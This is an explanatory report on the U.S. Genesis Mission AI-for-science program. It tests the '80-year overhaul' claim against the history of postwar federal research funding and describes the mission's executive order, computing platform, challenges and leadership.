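# Is the Genesis Mission the biggest overhaul of U.S. federal science in 80 years?

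## What did The Next Web say, and what was it describing?

The Genesis Mission is a United States government program to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and the Department of Energy (DOE) leads it. The Department of Energy (2025) announced that day that the goal is for American science and engineering to become twice as productive, and have twice the impact, within ten years. On July 22, 2026, the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the program. The Next Web, a technology news site, covered the news that day in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, whose headline also called the move the "biggest federal science overhaul in 80 years".

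That is a large claim, since the last eighty years include the founding of the National Science Foundation and NASA, and the whole Apollo program. Testing it requires knowing what it refers to, and the article is less clear about that than it first appears.

Most of the article is about the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had announced the $5 billion, and more than 15 agencies were to contribute research awards, funding, datasets and facilities. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a summit in Washington that the program had selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The largest, Prometheus, would receive $60 million over three years to apply AI to the design, licensing, manufacture and operation of nuclear reactors. DOE picked the 278 projects in its own funding round, which had about $293 million available, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government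 technology. The $5 billion does not pay for them, though the article's opening summary reads as if it does.

The Next Web also covered a policy report to the president, Kratsios's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), hereafter the New Golden Age report. According to the article, Kratsios wants to shift federal research money away from universities and toward AI-powered research systems and individual scientists. He offers as a model an existing award that gives selected biomedical researchers up to $700,000 a year for five years without requiring a detailed experimental plan. Agencies with at least $3 billion in research authority have 90 days to submit plans for carrying out the report. The Next Web described all this as an attempt to reshape roughly $200 billion in annual federal research spending.

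### Who pays for federal science, and who decides

Several agencies fund American science, and no single ministry runs it. Most of the research they fund serves their own missions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) explains.

DOE is responsible for nuclear weapons as well as energy and is a major funder of physics. Its 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors, hold its supercomputers and large scientific instruments, which largely explains why a program on AI for science started at DOE. The National Science Foundation (NSF) makes grants for basic research in most fields outside medicine, largely to people at universities. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, fund biomedical research on a much larger scale. Universities depend heavily on both. Gowder, writing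 for the innovation-policy group SSTI, reports that in fiscal year 2024 Health and Human Services accounted for about 59% of federal science and engineering support to universities and colleges, and NSF for about 15%.

Two White House offices also matter, although neither makes research grants. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs, advises the president on science. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and writes rules that agencies follow when they award grants. OMB has more control over the agencies, since their budget proposals go through it.

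But Congress provides the money, mainly through annual appropriations bills, and nine of the twelve regular bills carry research funding. The president's budget is a request that Congress can ignore. For fiscal year 2026, Congress largely rejected the president's proposed cuts, and many science agencies received roughly flat funding, according to *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. NSF received about $8.75 billion.

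The Congressional Research Service (2026) estimated federal research and development at $192.2 billion for fiscal year 2025, which most people round to $200 billion. Half of the federal total goes through the Defense Department. NCSES, the government's statistics center for science and engineering, put the department's share at $97.9 billion in fiscal year 2024. The $200 billion in the news stories therefore includes weapons development as well as research in fields such as biology and astronomy. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gave $200 billion as the overall cost of the overhaul. That figure is almost certainly the existing yearly budget, which Kratsios's report also puts at $200 billion, rather than the cost of the overhaul. Higher Ed Dive was more careful and wrote that the administration planned to shift "some of" the $200 billion away from academic institutions.

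### Where the eighty years come from

The White House made the 80-year claim about the New Golden Age report on July 21, the day before it announced the $5 billion. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* calls the report the "first comprehensive rethinking of the U.S. science and technology enterprise" since 1945, when Vannevar Bush, a wartime science adviser, made the case for federal support of basic research in *Science: The Endless Frontier*.

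The 80 years are the time between two documents, not the time since the government last reorganized its science agencies. Trump had already made the comparison with Bush in the March 2025 letter commissioning the report, which gave Kratsios the task "just as FDR tasked Vannevar Bush". Kratsios reprints the letter at the front of the report.

The White House's July 22 announcement, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), contains no 80-year claim. In it, one defense official does call the mission "an unprecedented opportunity", and the White House presents it as a new operating model for American science. But Kratsios, in the same release, calls the mission the "next chapter" in a tradition of national mobilizations that came with new institutions, which is, if anything, a claim of continuity. The White House mentions the New Golden Age report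 only near the end, where it notes that the Genesis Mission reflects some of the report's core themes.

The administration made a different claim about the Genesis Mission. *Trump's moonshot*, in the Washington Examiner, reported that when Trump signed the executive order, Kratsios called the mission the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since the Apollo program. The Next Web repeated this comparison a few paragraphs below its headline, but it conflicts with the headline if size is the measure. Apollo began in 1961, within the eighty years, and if the mission is the largest effort since Apollo, then Apollo was probably at least as large. Marshaling resources does seem different from overhauling a system, since Apollo put people on the Moon without changing how NSF or NIH chose what to fund. But in that case the size of the $5 billion doesn't support the headline, which then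 depends on how far the mission changes the way agencies work.

The Next Web was more accurate below the headline. The subheading applies "the biggest rethink of US science policy in 80 years" to the report, and the body of the article attributes the rethinking claim to the White House. Only the headline applies the 80-year claim to the $5 billion. Along the way, "first comprehensive" becomes "biggest", which turns a claim about scope into one about size. More importantly, "rethinking" becomes "overhaul". An adviser can rethink the research system on paper in a few months, but overhauling it requires agencies to change what they do, and they need Congress for much of that.

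Other outlets also used the stronger word, "overhaul". IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, wrote on July 22 that the administration had "proposed the most extensive overhaul" of American research in more than eight decades. *Trump's plan for science*, a New York Times story that ran in Puerto Rico's The San Juan Daily Star, reported that Kratsios told lawmakers the administration "intended to drastically overhaul" the country's approach. Both versions are defensible because they describe the overhaul as proposed or intended. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026), written for the American Institute of Physics, likewise treated the report as a set of recommendations.

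Most reporters who led with the funding left out the 80-year comparison. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026), an E&E News story, opens in almost the same terms as The Next Web and calls the funding one of the clearest signs yet of an effort to reshape federal science spending, which is a weaker claim than the 80-year comparison and easier to support. Neither *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) nor *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) makes a historical comparison in its headline.

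Still, The Next Web had some reason to connect the mission with the report. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, traces the mission partly to the March 2025 letter that led to the report. Kratsios recommends in the report that the government fully fund and expand the mission, and he promoted both before the House science committee on July 22. But the mission predates the report by eight months, so it can't be a result of the report. Universities also lead 168 of the 278 selected projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). That fits poorly with the turn away from universities that The Next Web stressed, and a reader who took the $5 billion as the first installment of the report's program wouldn't expect it.

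### Three ways to read the claim

Read literally, the headline is about the Genesis Mission alone. Under the mission, agencies that usually run separate programs are to use one shared system of computers, data and AI tools to work on problems the government has picked in advance, such as the causes of chronic disease or the reliability of the power grid. If that became the normal way to do federal research, "overhaul" might be a fair word. The obvious objection is that the mission is too small. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in a single year, that would be about one-fortieth of federal research and development, and AIP, the American Institute of Physics, pointed out that the executive order itself committed no funding.

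Donovan (2026), in *OSTP Vision for Science is a 'Golden Age' for Corporations*, argues that DOE is paying for the mission by redirecting money from its existing science programs, and reports hearing from scientists that every project must now be justified in terms of Genesis. If so, the mission could change much more than its budget suggests. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

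The White House's actual claim is about the report alone. Testing it means asking whether anyone had comprehensively rethought the system between 1945 and the report, and whether the report has any force. Donovan, a former OSTP official who now works for the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, doubts that it does, saying, "This is just a policy document." But the report comes with a budget memorandum from the heads of OSTP and OMB, which sets the 90-day deadline, and agencies tend to take OMB seriously. The White House has also continued the campaign, launching a further package on October 8, 2026, at a summit named after the report. Its announcement, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026), ranks that package only against the years since 2000.

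The broadest reading covers everything that has happened to federal science since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Much of this is missing from both July releases. FABBS reports that the president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut NSF by nearly 55%, to $4 billion. OMB has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, decide which research proposals receive federal money. Kovac reported that lawmakers at the July 22 hearing also asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. He said he wasn't aware of the details, defended the proposed rule as necessary, and said NSF awards would continue to be merit-based.

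Critics of the report think this wider setting matters most. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that in the context of the administration's other actions, the report is about weakening independence and empowering political appointees. Whether cuts, delays and new rules amount to an "overhaul" depends partly on how the word is defined, since it suggests rebuilding as well as removing. Some of the largest changes are still proposals, and Congress has already rejected similar cuts once. But if they go through, the 80-year description could prove roughly true of federal science as a whole, for reasons that have little to do with the $5 billion in the headline.

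## What system for funding science did the United States build after 1945?

The White House counts its 80 years from Vannevar Bush's report of July 1945 (hereafter The Endless Frontier). Congress took five years to act on the report, and by then other agencies had taken over most of the work Bush had in mind. The resulting postwar system is looser than the one he planned, with several federal agencies paying universities, national laboratories and companies to do research. Some of the differences from Bush's plan affect how new the Genesis Mission looks.

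### The wartime model

Before the Second World War the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of scientists to work on weapons. A year later Roosevelt made it part of a larger agency directed by Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered military medicine.

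Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that the office's leaders decided at the outset to contract research out rather than do it themselves, a radical choice at the time. The office's budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later. In total, it spent more than $536 million on some 2,500 contracts, with about 90% of the money going to ten states. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone employed more than 4,000 people at its peak.

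The contracts were unusual too. A contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report by a certain date, but chose its own methods. The office paid overhead as well as the direct cost of the research, partly to attract universities and firms that had other work.

On the weapons side, the office's own scientists and military officers came up with most of the projects and then looked for someone to carry them out. The medical committee invited proposals from laboratories. Panels of medical researchers gave each proposal a letter grade, and the committee usually funded what they recommended. Review by outside experts on that scale was new in biomedicine. Still, both sides of the office worked on wartime problems, and most of the work was applied.

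### What Bush proposed

On November 17, 1944, Roosevelt wrote to Bush asking how the lessons of OSRD could serve the country in peacetime. He asked about releasing wartime findings, continuing medical research, aiding research by public and private organizations, and training young scientists.

Bush had persuaded Roosevelt to make the request, according to the historian Daniel Kevles in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, and Gross and Sampat report that Bush and other advisers worked out the letter behind the scenes. They wanted an alternative to the plans of Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia. Kilgore wanted the government to plan research around social purposes, such as pollution control and cheap electricity for rural areas. He also wanted to spread some of the money geographically and to fund the social sciences. Bush thought the money should go to the best scientists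 wherever they were, and that private enterprise should work out the applications. He had already charged that one of Kilgore's bills put military preparedness ahead of the growth of knowledge, according to Physics Today's *NSF and postwar US science*. So people were already arguing over whether scientists or the government should choose research topics before the system was built.

*Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) made a mainly economic case to the president for government funding of basic research. Bush defined basic research as research "performed without thought of practical ends" and said it produces general knowledge. He called this knowledge "scientific capital" because industry, medicine and the military all draw on it later. Bush argued that industry wouldn't pay for enough basic research, since it has no immediate commercial value, and that the United States could no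 longer rely on a ruined Europe to supply it. Spending was also shifting toward applied research. Industry and government, whose research was nearly all applied, spent about six times as much on research as universities and research institutes did in 1930, and almost ten times as much in 1940.

Bush proposed a single new agency, the National Research Foundation, with divisions for medical research, the natural sciences, national defense, scientific education, and publications. The president would choose about nine unpaid members from outside the government, and they would appoint the director. Bush estimated that the agency would cost $33.5 million in its first year and $122.5 million by its fifth. Of the fifth-year total, $50 million would go to the natural sciences, $29 million to education, and $20 million each to medicine and defense.

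Bush thought five principles mattered more than how the agency was organized. Its funding had to be stable for years at a time, and it should be able to commit money for five years or longer. Its leaders should be chosen only for their understanding of research. It should fund outside organizations and run no laboratories of its own. Universities should keep control of their staff, their methods and the scope of their research, a point he called "of the utmost importance". Finally, the agency had to answer to the president and Congress.

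That last principle suggests Bush accepted some public control over public money, though he is often portrayed as wanting none. He told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people", as JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* points out. But under his plan the director would have answered to the foundation's members rather than to the president, which later caused trouble.

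Bush also allowed for more directed research than his reputation suggests. He wanted the science bureaus in the Agriculture, Commerce and Interior departments to stay where they were, because they were good at applying knowledge to their departments' problems. The foundation he proposed would have done long-range military research. He credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time, but noted that the government had not dictated how each institution did its part.

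### What the government built instead

President Truman, who received the report after Roosevelt's death, was less enthusiastic about it than Bush had hoped. While Congress argued over the foundation, other agencies took on work it was meant to do.

The agency that matters most for the Genesis Mission is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress established in 1946 to take over nuclear research from the military. It turned wartime laboratories at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley into national laboratories and added others, such as Brookhaven on Long Island, according to the Nuclear Museum. It set up Brookhaven after Columbia, MIT, Harvard and several other universities asked for a major laboratory in the region, according to a history from the National Academies Press. Contractors had run much of the wartime work, including the University of Chicago at Argonne and the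 chemical company Monsanto at Oak Ridge, and the commission continued to use contractors. The Department of Energy later inherited these laboratories.

Many scientists doubted that good basic research could happen there. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, describes a general assumption that only universities and private institutions offered the right climate for it. When the commission handed the Oak Ridge laboratory to another industrial contractor, Union Carbide, many saw this as a sign that the commission knew little about managing research.

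The Navy's Office of Naval Research, also founded in 1946, was paying astronomers, botanists, logicians and psychologists, among others, before NSF existed. NIH took over OSRD's medical portfolio. A small National Institute of Health had existed since 1930, but it spent most of its money in its own laboratories. Kevles reports that by 1950 it had become a group of seven institutes. The NIH budget reached $81 million in 1955, $400 million in 1960 and $1.4 billion in 1967. By the mid-1950s, at least a third of it went to fellowships and to research at universities and medical schools.

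Congress passed a bill for a science foundation in 1947, but Truman vetoed it on August 6. The bill gave all the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. They would have worked through a committee of nine, which would normally have appointed the director. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), Truman called this foundation "divorced from control by the people" and objected that the president would be responsible for carrying out the law but couldn't hold anyone to account for it. He also saw a conflict of interest, since most members would probably work for institutions eligible for the grants. He added that the veto would do little immediate harm, because the bill provided no new money and other agencies, which were already funding research without the foundation Bush had planned, would continue to do so.

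Three weeks later Truman released a plan of his own. A board under John Steelman, a White House aide, had surveyed American science and drawn up a ten-year program, with more emphasis on basic and medical research. Truman called it "a comprehensive survey" (Truman Library, 1947). This counts against the White House's claim that nobody comprehensively rethought the system between 1945 and 2026, since a presidential board did something very similar two years after Bush's report.

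Truman finally signed a law creating the National Science Foundation (NSF) on May 10, 1950, and announced it from a train in Pocatello, Idaho. The law had the president, rather than the foundation's board, appoint the director, and Truman wrote in his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950) that it met his earlier objections. NSF's *Important Historical Dates* lists a first budget of $225,000. That was less than 1% of what Bush had wanted for his foundation's first year. NSF's first grant, for $10,300, went to the Institute for Cancer Research.

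The Korean War began the same year and widened the gap. Kevles reports that the defense research budget more than quadrupled, to $3.1 billion in fiscal year 1953. About 90% of federal research and development money came from the armed services and the AEC, which devoted most of its research to weapons.

### How the money reached researchers

In the 1950s, a university chemist could seek money from the Navy, the AEC, NIH or NSF, each of which had its own reasons for funding research. This range of funders resulted more from the five-year delay in creating NSF than from anyone's plan. Bush had argued against splitting the sciences among agencies because he thought it would slow them down.

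The investigator-initiated grant became the usual form of support at NIH and NSF. A researcher proposes a project, outside scientists judge it against other proposals in a process called peer review, and the agency pays the researcher's university for the work. The wartime medical committee had used much the same procedure. Defense officials had more say over what they funded, but they listened to leading academic scientists about what was worth studying.

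Bush's medical advisers had recommended a somewhat different system. Their report, which Bush printed as an appendix, called for unrestricted grants to medical schools, along with fellowships and separate grants for large special projects. They warned that having a central agency pay for everything item by item would be too rigid and cost too much to administer. They also wanted an agency that could favor long grants, of up to ten years. Complaints about the project grant are therefore as old as the postwar system. The award that Kratsios holds up as a model provides five years of money without a detailed experimental plan, which is in some ways closer to what these advisers wanted than the ordinary grant is.

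Universities became the main performers of basic research, while companies concentrated on applied research and development. Much of the universities' money came from agencies with practical missions. According to Kevles, the military supplied about a third of federal research funds at large research universities in the 1950s, and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied most of the rest.

The government also kept OSRD's practice of paying overhead, now known as indirect costs. These are expenses that a university can't charge to any single project, such as buildings, electricity and accounting staff. Each university negotiates a rate with the government, based on its audited costs, and the agency adds that percentage of a grant's direct costs to the award. In an example from IFP's *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a project with $100,000 in direct costs brings the university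 another $50,000 at a rate of 50%. Indirect costs then make up a third of the total grant.

Negotiated rates are also higher than the rates actually paid, because some expenses, such as large equipment, don't count toward the calculation. In *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy*, Azoulay, Gross and Sampat (2025) used data from more than 350 institutions and found that the negotiated rate averaged 58%, while NIH paid about 42%. At 42%, indirect costs make up roughly 30% of a grant.

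### How much of this was Bush's doing?

Historians disagree about whether Bush's policy prevailed, mainly because they differ over which facts matter. Kevles thinks it did, in its essentials. Although NSF played a minor role and the military provided most of the funding, the system "still worked pretty much as Bush had proposed", because grants and contracts went to the scientists and universities that seemed most capable, without overt political control.

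Gross and Sampat put more emphasis on what Bush failed to get. Congress never created the single agency he proposed, and agencies with practical missions came to dominate research funding, which neither Bush nor his opponents had expected. Some of the most durable parts of the system, including indirect cost payments and patent rules, came from OSRD's contracts rather than from anything Bush specifically promoted in 1945. Gross and Sampat still accept that his report shaped the tone of the debate and helped bring about the division of labor between universities and firms. Daniel Kleinman's *Politics on the Endless Frontier* (1995) also treats NSF as only one of many agencies making research policy.

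Each view seems right about a different part of the system. Bush lost the argument about organization, but academic scientists got much of the freedom he wanted for them. That freedom applied to only a fairly small share of the money. Kevles notes that most defense research funds went to development, which means turning prototypes into finished hardware, and individual physicists were not free to choose which missiles to develop. He also points out that giving scientists so much latitude was a political decision, which politicians could change.

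The Endless Frontier became famous almost at once, but its central recommendation was carried out only five years later, after a veto and in a much smaller form. Comparing a new policy report with Bush's therefore sets a lower bar for the 80-year claim than it might seem to.

### Basic research, applied research and the linear model

People often credit or blame Bush for the "linear model" of innovation, in which basic research produces new knowledge, applied research finds a use for it, and development turns that use into a product. If the model is right, a government that wants new technology should mostly pay for basic research and let companies do the rest.

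Backhouse and Maas note that historians have examined whether Bush believed this. Parts of the 1945 text sound as if he did. Bush called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and wrote that new products rest on principles "developed by research in the purest realms of science". He also thought that supporting basic research and training scientists was the simplest way for the government to help industrial research.

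Other parts of Bush's report fit the linear model badly. He wrote that some small companies never receive any of the benefits of basic research, and he wanted the foundation to find better ways of moving research into industrial use. He described much of the research done by government agencies as intermediate between basic and applied, although elsewhere in the report he called most work in government laboratories applied. He also noted that nineteenth-century American engineers had made great advances by building largely on European discoveries, so a country could do well in technology without doing much basic science itself, at least for a while. Bush probably held the weaker view that technology eventually runs short of ideas without basic research and that only the government will pay for enough of it. That view doesn't imply that discoveries turn into products by themselves, or that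 all useful research starts from curiosity.

Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, has disputed even the weaker view that curiosity-driven research leads to new technology, arguing that technology more often sets the agenda for science. Mills and Mills (2020) defend Bush by pointing out that wartime inventions drew on prewar basic science. OSRD's record partly supports both sides. Its scientists relied on earlier work in nuclear physics and other fields, but they produced radar sets and medicines so quickly because someone had told them what problem to solve.

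In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes proposed to resolve this argument by asking two separate questions about any piece of research: does it seek fundamental understanding, and does it aim at some use? He thought it was a mistake to put basic and applied research at opposite ends of a line, where more of one had to mean less of the other. Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom sought understanding with no use in mind. Thomas Edison wanted working devices and had little interest in the underlying science. Louis Pasteur sought both, and helped found microbiology while trying to solve practical problems with spoiled drinks and disease. Stokes argued that governments should pay much more attention to research like Pasteur's.

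A lot of postwar research fits his description. The three armed services jointly supported an electronics laboratory at MIT, where physicists extended wartime microwave research and the military hoped to get their results into engineering practice faster. Kevles quotes a Defense Department directive that treated basic research as "an integral part of programmed research committed to specific military aims". The AEC also paid for physics with no obvious military use. In 1959 President Eisenhower backed a two-mile electron accelerator at Stanford, a $100 million proposal then before the commission. The Cold War case for such machines was mainly that they brought prestige and might lead to something important to national security.

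Mission-directed research, in which the government picks the problem in advance, was therefore part of the postwar system from the start, and for many years it received most of the money. The national laboratories, which date from the Manhattan Project and predate NSF, were also part of that system. When DOE uses them to work on problems chosen in Washington, it does what the AEC did in the 1940s, with different tools. The Genesis Mission would break with the postwar system more clearly if NSF and NIH adopted its way of choosing research in place of investigator-initiated grants.

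## What did the Genesis Mission set up, and who directs it?

In an executive order on November 24, 2025, President Trump told DOE to build a shared computing platform and draw up a list of scientific problems. Any other agency that joins the Genesis Mission must use the platform to work on those problems. The order creates no new agency and doesn't require NSF or NIH to change how they choose research.

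### The executive order

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The goal of doubling research productivity within a decade comes from a Department of Energy press release of the same day, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). It isn't in the order, so it has no legal force. The goal also covers much more than federal research. According to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), Darío Gil, the mission's director, wants to double the productivity of the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", which is about five times what the federal government spends on R&D. The White House has since written of doubling research output, an easier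 target because output can also rise with spending.

The order splits leadership between the energy secretary and Kratsios. The energy secretary carries out the mission within DOE and runs the platform. Kratsios, as the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body. This split probably explains why DOE calls the mission DOE-led, while NASA describes it as led by OSTP, Kratsios's office. DOE did most of the visible work in the first eight months, but Kratsios's role became more important once other agencies joined.

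Much of the order consists of deadlines, nearly all of them for DOE.

| Due date | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Send the science adviser at least 20 challenges of national importance |
| Within 30 days of that submission | Expand the list with other agencies (a task for the science adviser) |
| February 22 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| March 24 | Identify a first set of data and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
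| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| August 21 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, then every year | Report progress to the president |

DOE published its challenges on February 12. The expanded list came out on July 22, about five months later than the order called for, though the agencies may have agreed on it earlier. The annual report goes to the president through Kratsios and the head of OMB, and DOE doesn't have to publish it.

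The order's dates are firmer than the duties attached to them. DOE only had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform by August. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order, so DOE can build the platform only with money that Congress has provided for purposes that cover it. The order's references to existing law set a similar limit, because a president can't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't granted. Only agencies "participating in the Mission" have to use the platform, so under the order's text NSF or NIH could have stayed out.

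A later president could also revoke the order. According to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that to outlast changes in politics, the mission needs Congress to provide more research money and write the mission into law with bipartisan support.

### How the platform would work

The American Science and Security Platform would connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers, laboratories and data in what Gil calls "one closed-loop system". The chronic disease challenge in *Genesis Mission*, the department's catalog of the national challenges, shows how the loop would run.

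The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would first provide access to studies that follow people's health over many years, and the Environmental Protection Agency would add its measurements of chemicals. Someone has to clean, label and link these records before a model can learn from them. Researchers would then use DOE's supercomputers to train foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to narrower tasks. These models would connect chemical exposures and genetic background with changes in the body and later illness.

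The next step would be AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out a series of steps, such as proposing a hypothesis, running a simulation and designing an experiment. Automated laboratories would then test large numbers of common chemicals, while simulations estimated the effects of mixtures not tested directly. The results would go back into the data, which researchers would use to train better models for the next round.

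This approach suits problems like chemical safety. DOE notes that tens of thousands of chemicals are in commercial use with little data on their safety for humans. No laboratory could test every combination, so a model that picked the most informative experiments would save a lot of work. But the loop depends on the laboratory step, because the platform will also include synthetic data generated by DOE's computers, and models that learned mostly from other models' output could repeat those models' mistakes.

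Two groups of laboratory teams are building much of the platform. One is building the American Science Cloud, which connects the laboratories' computers and data and gives users a single way to reach them. The work includes cataloging and moving data, allocating computer time and controlling access. The Department of Energy's March 2026 slide deck *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists the supercomputing centers at Oak Ridge and Argonne among the cloud's first partners and notes that the cloud builds on an existing program to link DOE's research facilities.

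The other group is the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which makes reusable software for the teams working on the challenges. Its members prepare data, evaluate models, and work on AI agents and their safety. DOE gave Argonne an award for the consortium in December 2025, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. The consortium is separate from the Genesis Mission Consortium, which outside organizations join.

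DOE also wants new computers. It already runs some of the world's fastest, including Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, and the March slides show several more on the way. Discovery and Doudna are the next large machines at two of DOE's main computing centers. AMD is a partner in Lux, and Oracle and NVIDIA are partners in Equinox and Solstice. Gil argues that DOE's existing machines are excellent for high-precision simulation and that the country needs a new generation of AI supercomputers to complement them. He was still arguing this in June.

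DOE's web pages now call the platform "SI-driven". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI. The term usually means a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities, but DOE uses it for the same AI systems as before.

### What was running by late 2026

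In February 2026 DOE promised an early version of the platform within the year. After several delays and false starts, it demonstrated one in a prerecorded video at its Washington summit on July 22. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that some people in the audience were disappointed not to see it live, while others were glad to see anything at all. The director of one national laboratory, whose staff had built components of the platform, said it was the first time he had seen it.

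The video showed a gateway where researchers can choose an AI model and start work without waiting for their institution to buy access. Users from laboratories, universities and companies would sign in once, with credentials from their own institution. The 17 laboratories have many different operators, and an Oak Ridge official described single sign-on as an administrative problem as well as a technical one.

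In July, DOE chose 278 project teams representing 342 institutions, and all the teams were to get access. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) described the American Science Cloud as launched. But four months after the summit, Gil said that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). In December, DOE still wrote that the mission "is building" the platform.

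By late 2026, DOE had a way for users to access the platform, AI models to use there and powerful computers to support it, but much of the data wasn't ready. The full system, in which AI agents would direct automated laboratories and learn from the results, was still mostly a plan. Building such laboratories is one of the national challenges.

The best candidate for a working demonstration is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, announced it in June (NNSA, 2026). NNSA engineers developed the vehicle with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. The agency called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform" and reported that the work was faster and cheaper than usual. Aires Tide suggests that the tools can speed up engineering design, though NNSA was judging its own project.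 It is weaker evidence that they can speed up discovery in fields such as biology, where experiments are often the slow part.

Some of the mission's other work was already under way elsewhere. The March slides list ten projects that had started, apparently including an early stage of Prometheus, the reactor project that received the largest award in July. The challenge on veterans' health continues a DOE partnership with the Department of Veterans Affairs that began in 2016, nine years before the mission. Oak Ridge holds secure copies of the veterans' clinical and genetic data, and researchers have used them in more than 50 publications on subjects such as suicide prevention and prostate cancer. The partnership is probably the best evidence that pooling data across agencies can work.

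### The challenges and the agencies

DOE chose its first 26 challenges mostly from its own fields, such as fusion, particle accelerators, quantum computing, microelectronics and critical minerals. It set numerical targets for a few. For the electricity grid, it wanted AI to make planning and operating decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve cost and reliability by up to 10%. In materials science, it wanted to cut development times from decades to months. Another challenge was to digitize eighty years of nuclear research and make it searchable.

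The July list has 33 challenges under five themes: four on health, five on industry, seven on energy and infrastructure, eight on scientific discovery, and nine on national security. Most of the security challenges are about nuclear weapons or detecting nuclear threats. The clearest additions are the health challenges and the analysis of NASA's archives from decades of space missions. Some older topics became broader. For example, a challenge about constructing and operating buildings seems to have become one about American infrastructure in general, with the Department of Transportation as a partner.

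The challenges differ a lot in how tightly they direct research. The drug discovery challenge has a fairly definite goal, to halve within ten years the time it takes to bring a treatment to patients. But "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" could cover the work of nearly any particle physicist or cosmologist. Researchers in such a field might have to use AI to qualify for money, but wouldn't necessarily have to change the question they study.

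Under the order, the energy secretary proposes challenges, and Kratsios reviews and expands the list with the other agencies. The secretary must then update the list every year to reflect scientific progress, national needs and the administration's research priorities. University scientists have no formal role in this process, although DOE's laboratories employ many scientists who could advise on it.

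The White House and DOE say more than 15 agencies are participating, while *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), from UIDP, an association of universities and companies, gives 20. These figures don't conflict, but the difference may also come from how people count the parts of departments. The White House announcement names 12 departments and independent agencies if the standards agency NIST stands for the Commerce Department, or 15 if NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and NNSA also count separately from their parent departments.

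Agencies also differ in how much they contribute. Many supply data or expertise, while DOE provides most of the computing. A larger number of agencies is therefore weak evidence of how far any of them has changed its own research.

### Who steers the mission?

Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Gil, an under secretary who used to run IBM's research division, in charge on the day of the order. The technical director is Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and his deputy is Rick Stevens of Argonne, according to a presentation by Bremer (2026). Under them, five teams from the national laboratories cover data, infrastructure, models, challenges and partnerships. Political appointees therefore set the priorities, while laboratory scientists make most of the technical decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission and its laboratories divided the work in a similar way.

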